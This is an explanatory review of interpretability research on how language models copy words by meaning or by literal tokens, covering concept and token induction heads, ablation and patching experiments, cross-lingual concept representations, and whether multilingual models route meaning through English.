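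The two matching scores also don't show how a head at the second "bolt" finds *wing*. The head needs information at *wing* that the word came after the first "bolt". A token induction head can use the record of the previous token, but the token before *wing* is *ax*, so the model must link the end of the word to what came before its beginning.

### Do these heads copy words or strings of tokens?

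A head could raise the probability of *ax* by copying several tokens at once, whether or not they form a word. To check, Feucht and colleagues also measured how much each head raises the probability of the second token in the random strings. A head that copies lists of tokens should promote the second token of a random string as much as the second token of a name.

Some heads promoted the second random token, but in every model the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that concept heads copy meaningful units.

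Comparing names with random strings is a useful control, but the threefold difference could have another cause. The second token of a name is often fairly predictable from the first, while a random token isn't. Suppose *ax* has a probability of 0.0010 after *w* and a random second token has a probability of 0.0001. A head that doubled both probabilities would add ten times as much to the first as to the second. A head that treats names and random strings alike could therefore still produce a threefold difference.

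Comparing changes in log-probability would avoid this problem, because doubling a probability adds the same amount to its logarithm from any starting point. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses log-probability to find concept and token heads by patching on two new datasets. It then removes these heads to see which kind of copying matters when a model has to use the right pronoun for someone.

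The control also wouldn't detect a head that attends to the end of a word and copies only the literal token there. If such a head supplied *wing*, later layers could combine it with *w* and infer *ax* from patterns the model learned from English words, which they couldn't do for a random string. For a two-token name, the head wouldn't need this help, since the second token is the last one.

Two findings make it less likely that these heads copy only a word's last token. Erasure suggests that the literal token is hard to read at the end of a word by the time these heads act. And when researchers patch the heads' outputs from one translation prompt into another, the model can write the source prompt's word in a language other than that prompt's target language, which copying the last token wouldn't explain.

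Testing heads one at a time can also miss some of them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows this for token copying, using prompts that repeat a block of 128 random tokens. Five heads that behave like induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of the model's ability to predict the second copy from the first. The model's weights were used to identify a larger group in which these heads cluster, and ablating that group removed almost all of the ability. The group's other members had almost no effect individually. Concept heads may have similar low-scoring partners, so the top-ranked heads probably aren't a complete list.

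### Reading meaning through the heads' weights

The weights of the concept heads provide evidence that doesn't depend on tiny changes in probability. With *V* for the matrix that computes a head's values and *O* for its output matrix, *O* × *V* × *h* is what the head would write if it attended only to the state *h*. Feucht and colleagues add up these products for the *k* highest-scoring concept heads to make what they call a concept lens:

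```text
L = sum over the top k concept heads of ( O × V )
```

Multiplying a state by *L* should keep the information that these heads normally copy and weaken the rest. The logit lens then shows which words the result makes most likely. For example, Llama-2-7b receives "cardinals" as two tokens, *card* and *inals*. At *inals*, the concept lens brings up words about sport, Catholicism or birds, depending on the rest of the prompt. A head that copied only literal tokens would not carry this difference, because the tokens are the same in each case. A token lens, made in the same way from token induction heads, brings out how a word is written.

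Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, put the lenses to a stricter test. They took up a well-known idea from word2vec, a 2013 method for turning words into vectors: if the vectors capture meaning, then subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" should give something close to "queen". For capital cities, the test is whether

```text
L × Athens − L × Greece + L × China ≈ L × Beijing
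```

Each name stands for Llama-2-7b's state at the last token of that name, after a short introduction such as "She travelled to". The answer counts as correct if it is closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task. The nearest word was correct 80% of the time with the concept lens and 47% with the raw states. For capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model did when answering such questions after five examples.

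The token lens worked better for spelling changes, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing". Plural nouns worked with either lens, which makes sense because "cows" differs from "cow" in both meaning and spelling. Plural verbs such as "search" and "searches", which differ mostly in grammatical agreement, worked only with the token lens.

The separation is imperfect. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens beat a lens made from all the model's attention heads. Forms such as "dancing" gave less accurate results than capital cities, although they seem simpler, and the wrong answer was often one of the words the researchers had put into the sum. Opposites can't work, because "possible" − "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" − "possible", which is only true if the two words have the same vector.

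The test is also easier than it may sound, because the nearest word comes from a limited list. But the raw states were tested with the same list, so the limit doesn't explain the gain from 47% to 80%. That gain is good evidence that the heads' weights pick out meaning, especially since the researchers had chosen the heads only for how well they copied names. It doesn't show that the model does this arithmetic itself, because the lens adds up heads from different layers as if they all read the same state, which never happens in a normal run.

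The number of heads affects how selective the lens can be, and these experiments used the top 80. One head in Llama-2-7b can transmit at most 128 independent directions, out of the 4,096 in the residual stream. Eighty heads together could cover all 4,096, and the researchers found that their lenses do. A lens therefore transmits some directions much more strongly than others, but doesn't strictly confine states to a smaller subspace. When Feucht and colleagues set all but the strongest 256 directions to zero, accuracy on the tasks they checked stayed the same. The information the arithmetic needs therefore fits into about 6% of the available dimensions, at least in this model.

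### Other kinds of induction head

Several other kinds of head have similar names but do different things. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes n-gram heads, which match a longer run of earlier tokens but still work with literal tokens. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports heads in the small open-weight model InternLM2-1.8B that attend to one word and promote a related one. If a text says that a pen is for writing, such a head might attend to "pen" and promote "writing", whereas a concept induction head would promote "pen". *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-70B on sequences of arbitrary tokens in patterns such as ABA or ABB, and found symbolic induction heads. These predict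 whether A or B comes next, and other heads then fetch the token. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026), small models trained on similar patterns solved the task without symbolic induction heads, so a model doesn't need such heads to follow an abstract rule. In Llama-3-70B, scores for symbolic induction heads barely correlated with those for token induction heads (r = 0.13), but correlated strongly with those for function vector heads (r = 0.82), whose output represents the task to perform. Concept induction heads may also overlap with function vector heads. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the head with the highest concept copying score also has the highest function vector score.

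## What does a model do when one way of copying is removed?

The copying scores rank heads by their individual effects, which are very small for almost every head. Removing many heads together is a harsher test. If a model has two ways of copying, it should still be able to repeat text without its concept heads, but translate poorly. Removing its token heads should make it worse at copying nonsense text, while leaving it able to copy meaning.

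### Two lists of words

Feucht and colleagues tested this with prompts that contain two numbered lists. The first has ten words. The second gives a counterpart for each word in the same order, and stops just before the last one. Shortened to four words, a French prompt of this kind looks like this:

```text
French vocab:
1. neige
2. pomme
3. chien
4. saumon

English translation:
1. snow
2. apple
3. dog
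4.
```

The model should continue with "salmon". The researchers used the same layout for synonyms, antonyms and capitalised words. In two more tasks, the second list repeats the first. One of these tasks uses English words and the other uses random tokens. They ran 1,024 prompts per task and counted an answer as correct if its first token was right. They also dropped pairs in which both words start with the same token, so a model can't pass the translation task by copying the beginning of the French word.

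To remove heads, they used mean ablation at every token position, with averages from 1,024 random documents. They worked down the concept ranking from the top, removing more and more heads, and then did the same with the token ranking. In Llama-2-7b the results looked like this:

| Task | Example | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | neige → snow | Falls sharply | Survives |
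| Synonyms | big → large | Falls sharply | Survives |
| Antonyms | messy → neat | Falls sharply | Survives |
| Capitals | snow → SNOW | Survives | Survives |
| English copying | snow → snow | Survives | Survives |
| Nonsense copying | random tokens → the same tokens | Survives | Fails |

The gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest when about 80 concept heads (8% of the model's heads) were removed. All these results are relative to the intact model's performance. The intact model was poor at synonyms, so the synonym row is based on fewer correct answers than the others.

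Removing the concept heads harms translation more than repetition, whereas when the token heads are removed, translation survives and the model fails to repeat random tokens. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. The first result alone would be much weaker evidence that the two kinds of heads do different jobs, because translating a word is harder than repeating it, and almost any damage to the network might harm translation first. Difficulty can't explain both results, since removing the token heads harms the easier task.

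The case for two routes in human readers has the same form. Feucht and colleagues point out that Marshall and Newcombe described deep dyslexia and then, in 1973, the opposite condition, surface dyslexia, in which people can read a word only by sounding it out.

The model could still copy English words after the researchers removed either group of heads, which is expected if either route can repeat a familiar word. But they removed only one group at a time. If there are only two routes, removing both groups together should break English copying too. Without that test, the results don't rule out a third group of heads that also helps copy English.

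Translation might also fail partly because the ablation removes information about which task to perform. The first concept head removed from Llama-2-7b, head 14.1, is also the model's top function vector head, and removing function vector heads harms translation too. The ablation therefore shows that concept heads matter for tasks involving meaning, but not how much of the damage comes from losing the word to be translated.

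### Models and words that don't fit

In all four models, removing concept heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms much more than it harmed surface tasks. The other results vary. Llama-3-8b seems to use both kinds of head for capital letters. Removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7b also made it worse at copying nonsense, probably because more of its heads rank high on both lists.

Pythia-6.9b is the exception. Removing its token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms, while capitals and English copying held up fairly well. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation. They note that Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other three models, and suggest that its two kinds of copying may still be partly fused. Pythia does show half of the dissociation, but differences in task difficulty alone could explain that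 half.

Word length might also have produced the split. The researchers had picked the concept heads because these heads promoted the second token of a name, so they might matter for long words rather than for meaning. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment in Llama-2-7b with words of one, two or three tokens, using 256 prompts per task. Removing concept heads still hurt translation more than copying for single-token French words, but the gap was smaller and less clear than for words of two or three tokens.

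Length therefore matters, but it is not the whole explanation. When a French word is a single token, a head that copies the next token also copies the whole word, and later layers could presumably translate it. Feucht and colleagues accept that token heads may help with meaning in such cases.

### Sentences

In the ablation with the most striking results, Feucht and colleagues put a sentence from Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* in the prompt twice to encourage copying. Llama-2-7b repeated the sentence exactly when intact, but wrote something close to a paraphrase with 32 token heads removed. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", and reordered other phrases.

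This resembles the patient who read CANARY as "parrot", although most of the rewording is of phrases rather than single words. Llama's paraphrase is imperfect, since Nabokov's narrator rereads his comments "not without pleasure" and Llama's version omits the pleasure. OLMo-2-7b kept the mention of pleasure but had the narrator reread the poet's lines instead of his own comments. Pythia-6.9b added the unsupported claim that the comments were "in general, true". When the researchers removed only 16 of its token heads and gave it more of the sentence to start from, it changed little except the position of one phrase.

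Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 heads because that number produced rewording without stopping copying altogether. The effect still depended on the text. They removed the same number of heads and had the models write out a whole second list of English words, this time without nine completed entries to follow. Llama-3-8b copied the words but left out the numbers. Llama-2-7b wrote sentences around the words, including one for "visage" about a face covered in bandages. OLMo-2 and Pythia copied none of the words and repeated headings such as "English to French". The English copying that remained in the accuracy test is therefore a narrower ability than copying a list from scratch.

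These are selected examples, along with a Python snippet that the researchers treated the same way. They don't show how often a model without token heads produces a faithful paraphrase, and no later study seems to have measured it. A proper measurement would need a few hundred ordinary sentences, a check that each output keeps the meaning, and a comparison with removing 32 other heads, since a damaged model might reword text for reasons unrelated to copying.

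*Translation Heads* (2026) provides some sentence-level evidence of the opposite kind of damage, in which a model loses content but keeps writing in the right language. When Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, translates English into French without the 1% of heads that matter most for carrying the content, its output is still consistently French, but it leaves out information or fails to preserve the full meaning. Removing the heads that matter most for the choice of language makes the model mix French with English and other languages. These are also illustrative examples.

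The heads that carry content probably do more than translate. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) removed the ten heads with the largest positive effect on correct translations. As expected, BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation, fell significantly. But the model also got worse at judging whether sentences were acceptable and at answering multiple-choice questions, neither of which involves a second language. This is consistent with the heads being a general route for meaning, but also with their being important for everything. The word lists are more informative because they include tasks the model can still do after heads are removed.

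### Choosing the right pronoun

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, by Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, looks for the two routes in other models and a different task. A typical prompt introduces a technician who "had been having a bad day" and calls him "he", then mentions a customer and calls her "she". It ends by saying that the technician had completed the repair, with a blank for the pronoun. A model that tracks the technician will choose "he", while one that repeats the latest pronoun will choose "she".

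Trinley and colleagues regard the first strategy as concept-level copying, because the model has to retrieve the technician and the pronoun as a unit. They regard the second as token-level copying. For each strategy they ranked the heads by patching on 50 prompts. They then set the top heads' outputs to zero at the last position, one after another, and measured accuracy on 50 new prompts:

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Concept heads removed | Accuracy before → after | Token heads removed | Accuracy before → after |
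|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |

In OLMo-2-1B, removing 11 concept heads reduced the number of correct answers from 47 out of 50 to 8, while removing 11 random heads lowered accuracy by only 7 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the chosen heads had no more effect than removing random ones, a difference of only two prompts. Trinley and colleagues suggest that Llama spreads this kind of copying over more heads.

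They draw the same conclusion about token copying in general. In OLMo-2-1B, lowering accuracy by 0.36 required removing 72 heads, and removing 72 random heads lowered it by 0.22. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* showed that ranking heads one at a time can miss much of a mechanism that involves so many heads.

The two increases in accuracy are the most interesting results. Removing a single token head raised Qwen's accuracy by 0.44, and the paper reports a rise of 0.40 for Llama, although its before and after figures differ by only 0.28. Trinley and colleagues take this to mean that the two routes compete, so weakening the model's tendency to copy the latest pronoun helps it choose the correct one. In the word lists, the two routes seemed to back each other up instead. Both could be true, since the routes lead to the same answer when the model only has to repeat an English word, but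 can lead to different answers when it has to choose a pronoun.

This explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't fit it well. In the paper's sample prompt for token copying, the technician comes second, so the latest pronoun is also the correct one. Repeating the latest pronoun shouldn't cause errors there, so it isn't clear what removing the heads corrected.

The paper's method for finding concept heads has a similar problem. It patches each head's output from a prompt that mentions the technician first into one that mentions the technician second, and looks for an increase in the probability of "he". But a head that always retrieved the technician's pronoun would write "he" in both prompts, so patching it would change nothing. The ranking must favour heads that respond to the order.

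"Concept" also seems to mean something different in this study. Feucht and colleagues use it for the content a head carries, such as a whole word made of several tokens. The pronouns here are single tokens, and the hard part is finding the right one. A head that looked at the "he" next to "technician" and copied it literally would succeed at this task, and Trinley and colleagues would count it as a concept head. To link the studies better, one could check whether these heads also score high on names of several tokens, or whether patching them into a French prompt produces "il".

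Some of the heads may not be copying at all. Trinley and colleagues conclude that models apply stereotypes through the same concept-level route, and most of their models guess "he" for a technician even without context. If a model writes "he" for that reason, the pronoun comes from training, not the prompt. The study is good evidence that a few heads matter a great deal for choosing pronouns in some models, but weaker evidence that these are the heads that translate words.

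### Copying a name without its exact tokens

Researchers can also leave every head in place and block attention only between particular positions. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, testing Qwen3-8B-Base with 100 names, mostly of famous people, and five kinds of prompt. One kind states that Orwell is a friend and then asks for the friend's name. Normally, the words after "Orwell" can attend to it. The researchers blocked this for every position except the last, where the answer begins, which could still attend to the name and the rest of the prompt.

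Almost half the time, the model then referred to the right person in different tokens, for example by answering "George" instead of "Orwell". It had evidently retrieved who the person was without retrieving the exact text. This is the closest result so far to a measured rate of paraphrase in a damaged model, but it overstates that rate because it counts answers such as "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien", which only add initials to the surname. A model can also give another name only for someone it knows from training. And since He and colleagues didn't remove token heads, the result doesn't show that those heads failed.

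In two of the five kinds of prompt, many answers were wrong. For example, when asked which of "apple", "mouse", "Nobel" and "flute" was a person's name, the model chose "mouse". In these prompts, the last position attended much less to the name in the late layers than before. When the researchers restored that attention, almost every answer referred to the right person again. The words after a name therefore seem to help the model find it.

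They don't usually store the name, though. When the last position could read every word except the name, nearly all the answers were wrong. Adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" corrected some of them, although that description fits many people. A false description hardly helped, and neither did "a human", which is true of everyone on the list.

He and colleagues also let the model read the name in only one block of 8 to 12 neighbouring layers at a time. The model produced the right person only when the block was in the second half of its 36 layers, with the largest contributions from around layer 20 and near the end. The best concept heads that Feucht and colleagues found were in early-middle layers, but their score is biased against late heads. The Qwen results suggest that some copying of whole names happens late, at least in that model.

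### Taking away the matching words

Mark Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, varied the question without changing the network. He hid an item in a long document with three similar ones, then asked the model about that item. Some questions used the item's key word, while others described the item without sharing any content words with it. For the second kind, the model had to find the passage by its meaning.

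When the relevant passage was about a thousand tokens back, questions that used a description instead of the exact word succeeded at least nine times in ten. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens they almost never did, even in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In Oskin's example, a model asked about a pet no longer finds a distant passage about a cat. Questions with the exact word still succeeded about nine times in ten at 32,000 tokens in Mistral-7B and at 128,000 in the large Llama model.

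Oskin also surveyed where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend when the model reads novels, and considers the pattern consistent with two routes, but did not test this by removing heads. The distance results cover only how a model finds a passage, which it must do before it can copy the passage's meaning. The word lists and pronoun prompts are all short, so they provide little evidence about whether copying by meaning still works across a long document.

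## Is the copied meaning independent of the language it was read in?

A model that turns the German "Buch" into the Italian "libro" has copied the concept BOOK, but the internal state that carried it may still be tied to German. If so, the model needs a specific way to get from German to Italian. If BOOK has the same form whichever language it came from, the model only needs a way to write BOOK in Italian. To distinguish these cases, Dumas and colleagues average the states for one concept over several languages and check whether the model can still use the result.

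### Two hypotheses

On the first hypothesis, which I'll call separate storage here only as a label for what the paper names H1, the state at the end of a word is roughly a sum of two parts:

```text
state("Buch") = z(BOOK) + z(German)
```

On one hypothesis, the vector z(BOOK) is the same in every language and z(German) is the same for every concept, so later layers can read or change either vector without affecting the other. On the rival hypothesis, bound storage, the model has one vector for BOOK read in German and another for BOOK read in Dutch, and the two need not have anything in common.

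The model would have much more to learn if it stored meaning bound to the input language. With ten languages, it would need a procedure for each of the 90 ordered pairs of languages. If it stored meaning separately from the input language, it would need only ten ways of turning a concept into a word, one for each output language.

Patching from a single source prompt can't show whether the copied meaning is independent of the source language. Suppose a researcher patches the state from the German word "Buch" into a French-to-Chinese prompt, and the model outputs the Chinese word for "book". The state may carry a language-independent meaning, z(BOOK), which the model then expresses in Chinese. Or it may carry a specifically German version of BOOK, which the model translates using a German-to-Chinese procedure.

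Averaging should help the model under one hypothesis and hurt it under the other. With separate storage, the mean over five input languages is

```text
mean state = z(BOOK) + mean of the five language vectors
```

so the concept survives at full strength. With bound storage, the mean is a mixture of five different vectors. If those vectors were all perpendicular to one another, the mixture would contain only a fifth of each, and the other four would act as noise for any procedure that expects one particular language. The model should then translate the concept less well than it does from a single source.

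### Averaging a concept over five languages

Dumas and colleagues ran the test with short translation prompts. Each gives five worked examples and then a word to translate, as in this French-to-Chinese prompt:

```text
Français: "eau" - 中文: "水"
Français: "main" - 中文: "手"
Français: "lune" - 中文: "月"
Français: "cheval" - 中文: "马"
Français: "porte" - 中文: "门"
Français: "citron" - 中文: "
```

The examples set the output language, and the last line supplies the concept, here LEMON. The researchers patched at the last token of "citron", from a chosen layer through the final one, and left the model to pick up the output language from the Chinese examples. They did not patch at the final quotation mark because, in Llama-2-7b, the choice of output language reaches that position before the concept does, so a state there that contains BOOK also contains the choice of Italian.

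They first used a single German-to-Italian source prompt. Then they replaced its states with the mean of the states from five source prompts. The input languages of these five were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. Each version used 200 pairs of source and target concepts.

With a single source, Llama-2-7b gave a very high probability to the source concept in Chinese, as both hypotheses predict. Patching in the mean raised that probability further, which counts against bound storage. Both patches worked when they began at any layer from 0 to 15 of the model's 32. When they began at layer 16 or later, the model went back to translating "citron", because information from that word had already reached the end of the prompt.

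Averaging can improve a measurement just by removing noise, so Dumas and colleagues added a control. They averaged states for the same German word over five German-to-Italian prompts with different worked examples, and this brought no improvement. The gain therefore comes from combining languages. They compare it to a majority vote, in which languages the model reads well make up for one it reads badly.

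The improvement also suggests that the storage isn't perfectly separate. A more realistic formula might include a third part that depends on both concept and language:

```text
state = z(concept) + z(language) + e(concept, language)
```

If the *e* parts for different languages are unrelated and similar in size, the average of five of them is about 45% as large as each one (1/√5), while z(concept) stays the same size. Averaging over German prompts alone would leave *e* unchanged, which matches the control. The results thus rule out storage that is wholly bound to the input language, but not storage that is partly bound to it.

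The choice of languages weakens the test a little. One of the five source prompts gives its input word in Chinese, the language of the expected answer, so the mean includes a state from which the model might get the Chinese word more directly. The 200 pairs also reuse a small set of words (41 source concepts and 38 target concepts in the paper's opening experiment), so the results for different pairs aren't fully independent.

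Still, the same improvement appeared in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. Aya 23 8B is a particularly useful check because its developers trained it to be multilingual, whereas the Llama 2 models' training data was mostly English.

### Can the model define what it has received?

Translating a word requires only enough information to pick out the right word, so Dumas and colleagues also asked models to describe the averaged concept. They wrote prompts that pair words with short definitions, such as an apple with a fruit of a certain colour, and end with a new word to define. At the last token of that word, they patched in the mean state for a different concept at all layers, then let the model write the definition.

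The researchers scored each definition by comparing it with those in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, using a separate network that turns sentences into vectors. The definitions from patched states were about as close to the dictionary's as those the model wrote when given the word directly, or slightly closer. Averaging over several languages again did slightly better than using one.

States from translation prompts worked about as well as states from definition prompts, so the model seems to build a similar representation of a word in both tasks. This extends the result beyond single-word answers, although a similarity score is a lenient measure because a definition of LEMON that would fit a lime just as well could still score highly.

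### Patching only the concept heads

Replacing the whole residual stream at a word moves everything the model has stored there. Feucht and colleagues ran a narrower version of the experiment, moving only the outputs of the concept induction heads. They took these outputs from the end of a Spanish-to-Italian prompt and patched them in at the end of a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, repeating the patch for each of ten generated tokens.

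When the Spanish word meant "child", the patched model wrote the Chinese word for "child". The source prompt contained no instruction to write Chinese, and the Japanese prompt contained a different concept. If the heads had carried the Spanish token or a finished Italian translation, the output should have been in Spanish or Italian.

In Llama-2-7b, the patch worked best with about 80 heads. Removing that same number also best separated translation from nonsense copying in the word lists. This agreement matters because the two experiments intervene on the same heads in opposite ways. Removing the heads' outputs harms translation, and supplying outputs from elsewhere changes what the model translates.

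Feucht and colleagues also patched from French–English into German–Russian and from Russian–Spanish into English–Japanese, in both Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. The effect was weakest for French–English into German–Russian, which is also where patching function vector heads did most to switch the output language. Since the top concept head is also the top function vector head in both models, patching it may transfer some of the choice of English along with the concept.

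The scoring is generous: an output counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer or forms part of one, so a single character from a two-character Chinese word would pass. Because each patch comes from one language pair, the experiment by itself doesn't rule out bound storage. It adds to the averaging test by showing that a small group of heads carries the part of the state that later layers can express in another language.

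### More concepts and less common languages

The concepts in both studies came from a list of 200 words that are easy to picture. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) used 398 nouns, including abstract ones such as "poverty", from a collection that human translators had put into many languages. Its main model was EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mostly on European languages.

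Their design also removes the problem with Chinese. They averaged over many source language pairs (42 for a French-to-English target prompt), always excluding English and both of the target's languages. They also required the whole word to be correct, since the first token alone can't distinguish "organ" from "organizer". For most target pairs, the patched model produced the concept at least as accurately as when it translated the word normally.

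Patching from a single source pair, the same one as in the target prompt, gave no such benefit. Accuracy was similar to ordinary translation or lower, especially for languages with less training data. This agrees with the control experiment by Dumas and colleagues.

Körner and colleagues included Estonian and Finnish, each about 1% of the training data. Once a patch had replaced the input word, the language of that word mattered much less than in ordinary translation. The output language still mattered, with the largest gains for English, smaller gains for Chinese and the smallest for Russian. A model can therefore hold a concept in a shared form and still be poor at writing it in a particular language.

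The model did worse on languages missing from its training data. It largely failed to translate to or from Welsh and Swahili, though it handled Cantonese fairly well, probably because Cantonese is similar to Mandarin. For the rarest concepts, patching into French-to-English and Spanish-to-English prompts produced more errors than ordinary translation did.

Native speakers examined the patched outputs, and their findings show that a "better" output in these experiments may only have picked the expected sense of an ambiguous word. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" without a patch and as "attorney", the expected answer, with one. The average combined the word's counterparts in other languages and left out the French word itself, which removed the French ambiguity and left the shared sense. Likewise, the Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning"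 to "tomorrow", although both are correct.

The patch also stopped some unwanted verbatim copying. Given the French "tour", the unpatched model repeated it, perhaps because English has a word with the same spelling. With the patch, it wrote "tower". Part of the improvement from averaging may therefore come from choosing one sense of a word or discouraging token copying, rather than from a clearer representation of the concept. This could also apply to the earlier results, though the effect is probably smaller for easily pictured nouns.

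More of the mistakes were partly right than completely wrong. The partly right ones included "dress" for SKIRT, "arrow" for ARCHER and "drink" for LIQUOR. The averaged state evidently conveyed the right area of meaning, but not always the exact concept.

### Is the shared form really English?

These averaging results rule out a shared representation tied to the input language, but they don't show that the representation is neutral between languages. If a model turned every word it read into an internal version of the English word, averaging its states for "Buch", "boek" and "libro" would combine three copies of the same English state, which the model could translate into Chinese without difficulty.

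*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) found evidence for an intermediate stop in English by applying the logit lens to Llama 2 models, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. When a model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the lens showed "flower" in the middle layers and the Chinese word only near the end. In the 80-layer version, no language stood out in the first 40 layers, English dominated in layers 41 to 70, and Chinese dominated in the last ten.

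English even appeared when the model only had to repeat a word in French, German or Russian, though less strongly than in translation. Chinese was the exception, because the Chinese word rose alongside the English one. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian words. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model detours through English less when it has a token for the whole word. That would make sense if token induction heads can copy such a word directly.

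In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found a similar pattern in whole sentences from four other models. For each word a model wrote, they checked whether the lens had shown its English equivalent in an earlier layer. For Mandarin, it had for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model with the widest language coverage. At least in Llama and Aya, this was more common for nouns and verbs than for words such as articles and prepositions.

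Schut and colleagues also tried steering the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a vector to the internal state. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. They argue that vectors from all languages should work about equally well in a universal space, and conclude that the models choose their content words in a space centred on English.

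The steering result is stronger evidence than the lens result because steering changes the output, but it has another plausible explanation. Models trained mainly on English probably represent English sentences more accurately, so English examples may give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all languages share. Steering vectors for the same topic pointed in fairly similar directions across languages. Schut and colleagues also blended the states for the same fact in two languages, and the models mostly kept the right answer while their output language shifted. We would expect this if models stored meaning separately from language, although the models leaned towards answering in English.

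In a more direct comparison, Körner and colleagues patched in either states from prompts that copied an English word or states averaged across languages other than English. For English output, the English states did best early in training, but the averages were not far behind. For Chinese and Russian output, the averages worked as well or better. If models converted meaning into English internally, the English states would have an advantage, so these results count against the simplest version of that claim. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the English states came from one language pair and did not benefit from averaging.

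Another way to test the idea is to leave English out of training. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on different mixtures of five languages, with up to 90% English, and one on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They broke the models' internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to something recognisable, and measured how evenly each feature was active across languages:

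```text
H = −(sum over languages of p × log p) / log(number of languages)
```

Here *p* is each language's share of the text sequences in which the feature was active, adjusted as if every language had the same amount of text. Scores range from 0 for a feature found in only one language to 1 for a feature found equally in all of them. In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again towards the end. Scores in the model without English followed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6.

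A shared space can therefore form without English, though this doesn't show what happens in a large model trained mostly on English. A feature with a high score is active in several languages, but it may not mean the same thing in each.

In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language. They led to a representation of largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

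The researchers then replaced the smallness features with heat features from an English prompt, and the model wrote the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the question used. English still had an advantage, because the features for largeness had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in other languages. The evidence that languages share features is causal, but some of the changes were unnatural. For instance, to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their usual strength.

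### Why a lens can show English in a shared state

These findings are easier to reconcile given that the logit lens compares a state with each token's output vector, which determines that token's score. The output vectors of English words may lie closer to the shared concepts simply because the model was trained to produce more English.

Take a state that contains only the concept FLOWER, with a strength of 8 and no language at all. Suppose the output vector for "flower" has a component of 0.9 along the concept's direction, and the vector for the Chinese 花 has 0.5. If a later layer adds a signal for Chinese that raises the Chinese word's score by 4.8, the scores change as follows:

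| State (all numbers invented) | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 | Share for "flower" of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only | 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 | 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 | 96% |
| Concept plus the signal for Chinese | 7.2 | 4.0 + 4.8 = 8.8 | 17% |

The lens would show English followed by Chinese even though the model never translated anything into English, because the first state lies closer to the English word. Wendler and colleagues similarly conclude that Llama 2's common language consists of concepts with a bias towards English, rather than of English words.

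The lens also doesn't show information that has no effect on the immediate choice of token. In the middle layers of the largest Llama 2 model, the states aligned only weakly with the output vectors as a whole. Much of their content lay in other directions, and later layers could still use it. Patching copies the whole state, including that content, so it can reveal a usable concept where the lens shows only a slight bias towards English.

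Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, show how much the choice of method matters. They applied several methods to the same internal states in models of seven to nine billion parameters, including the logit lens and the tuned lens, which first adjusts each state to resemble the model's final one. Another method ignored output words and compared each state with the typical states for each language to find the closest match.

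The ordinary lens gave considerably more weight to English than the other two methods. The gap between it and the comparison of states was especially clear in the third quarter of the layers, and in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. In Apertus, the most multilingual model in the study, both methods gave English little weight.

No method is clearly the right one. The tuned lens learns to predict the final output, so it may erase a real English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The comparison of states learns from text in known languages, so it may mainly pick up what remains of the input language. Bayazit and colleagues ran no interventions and say they can't determine from their results which method best reflects the model's computation.

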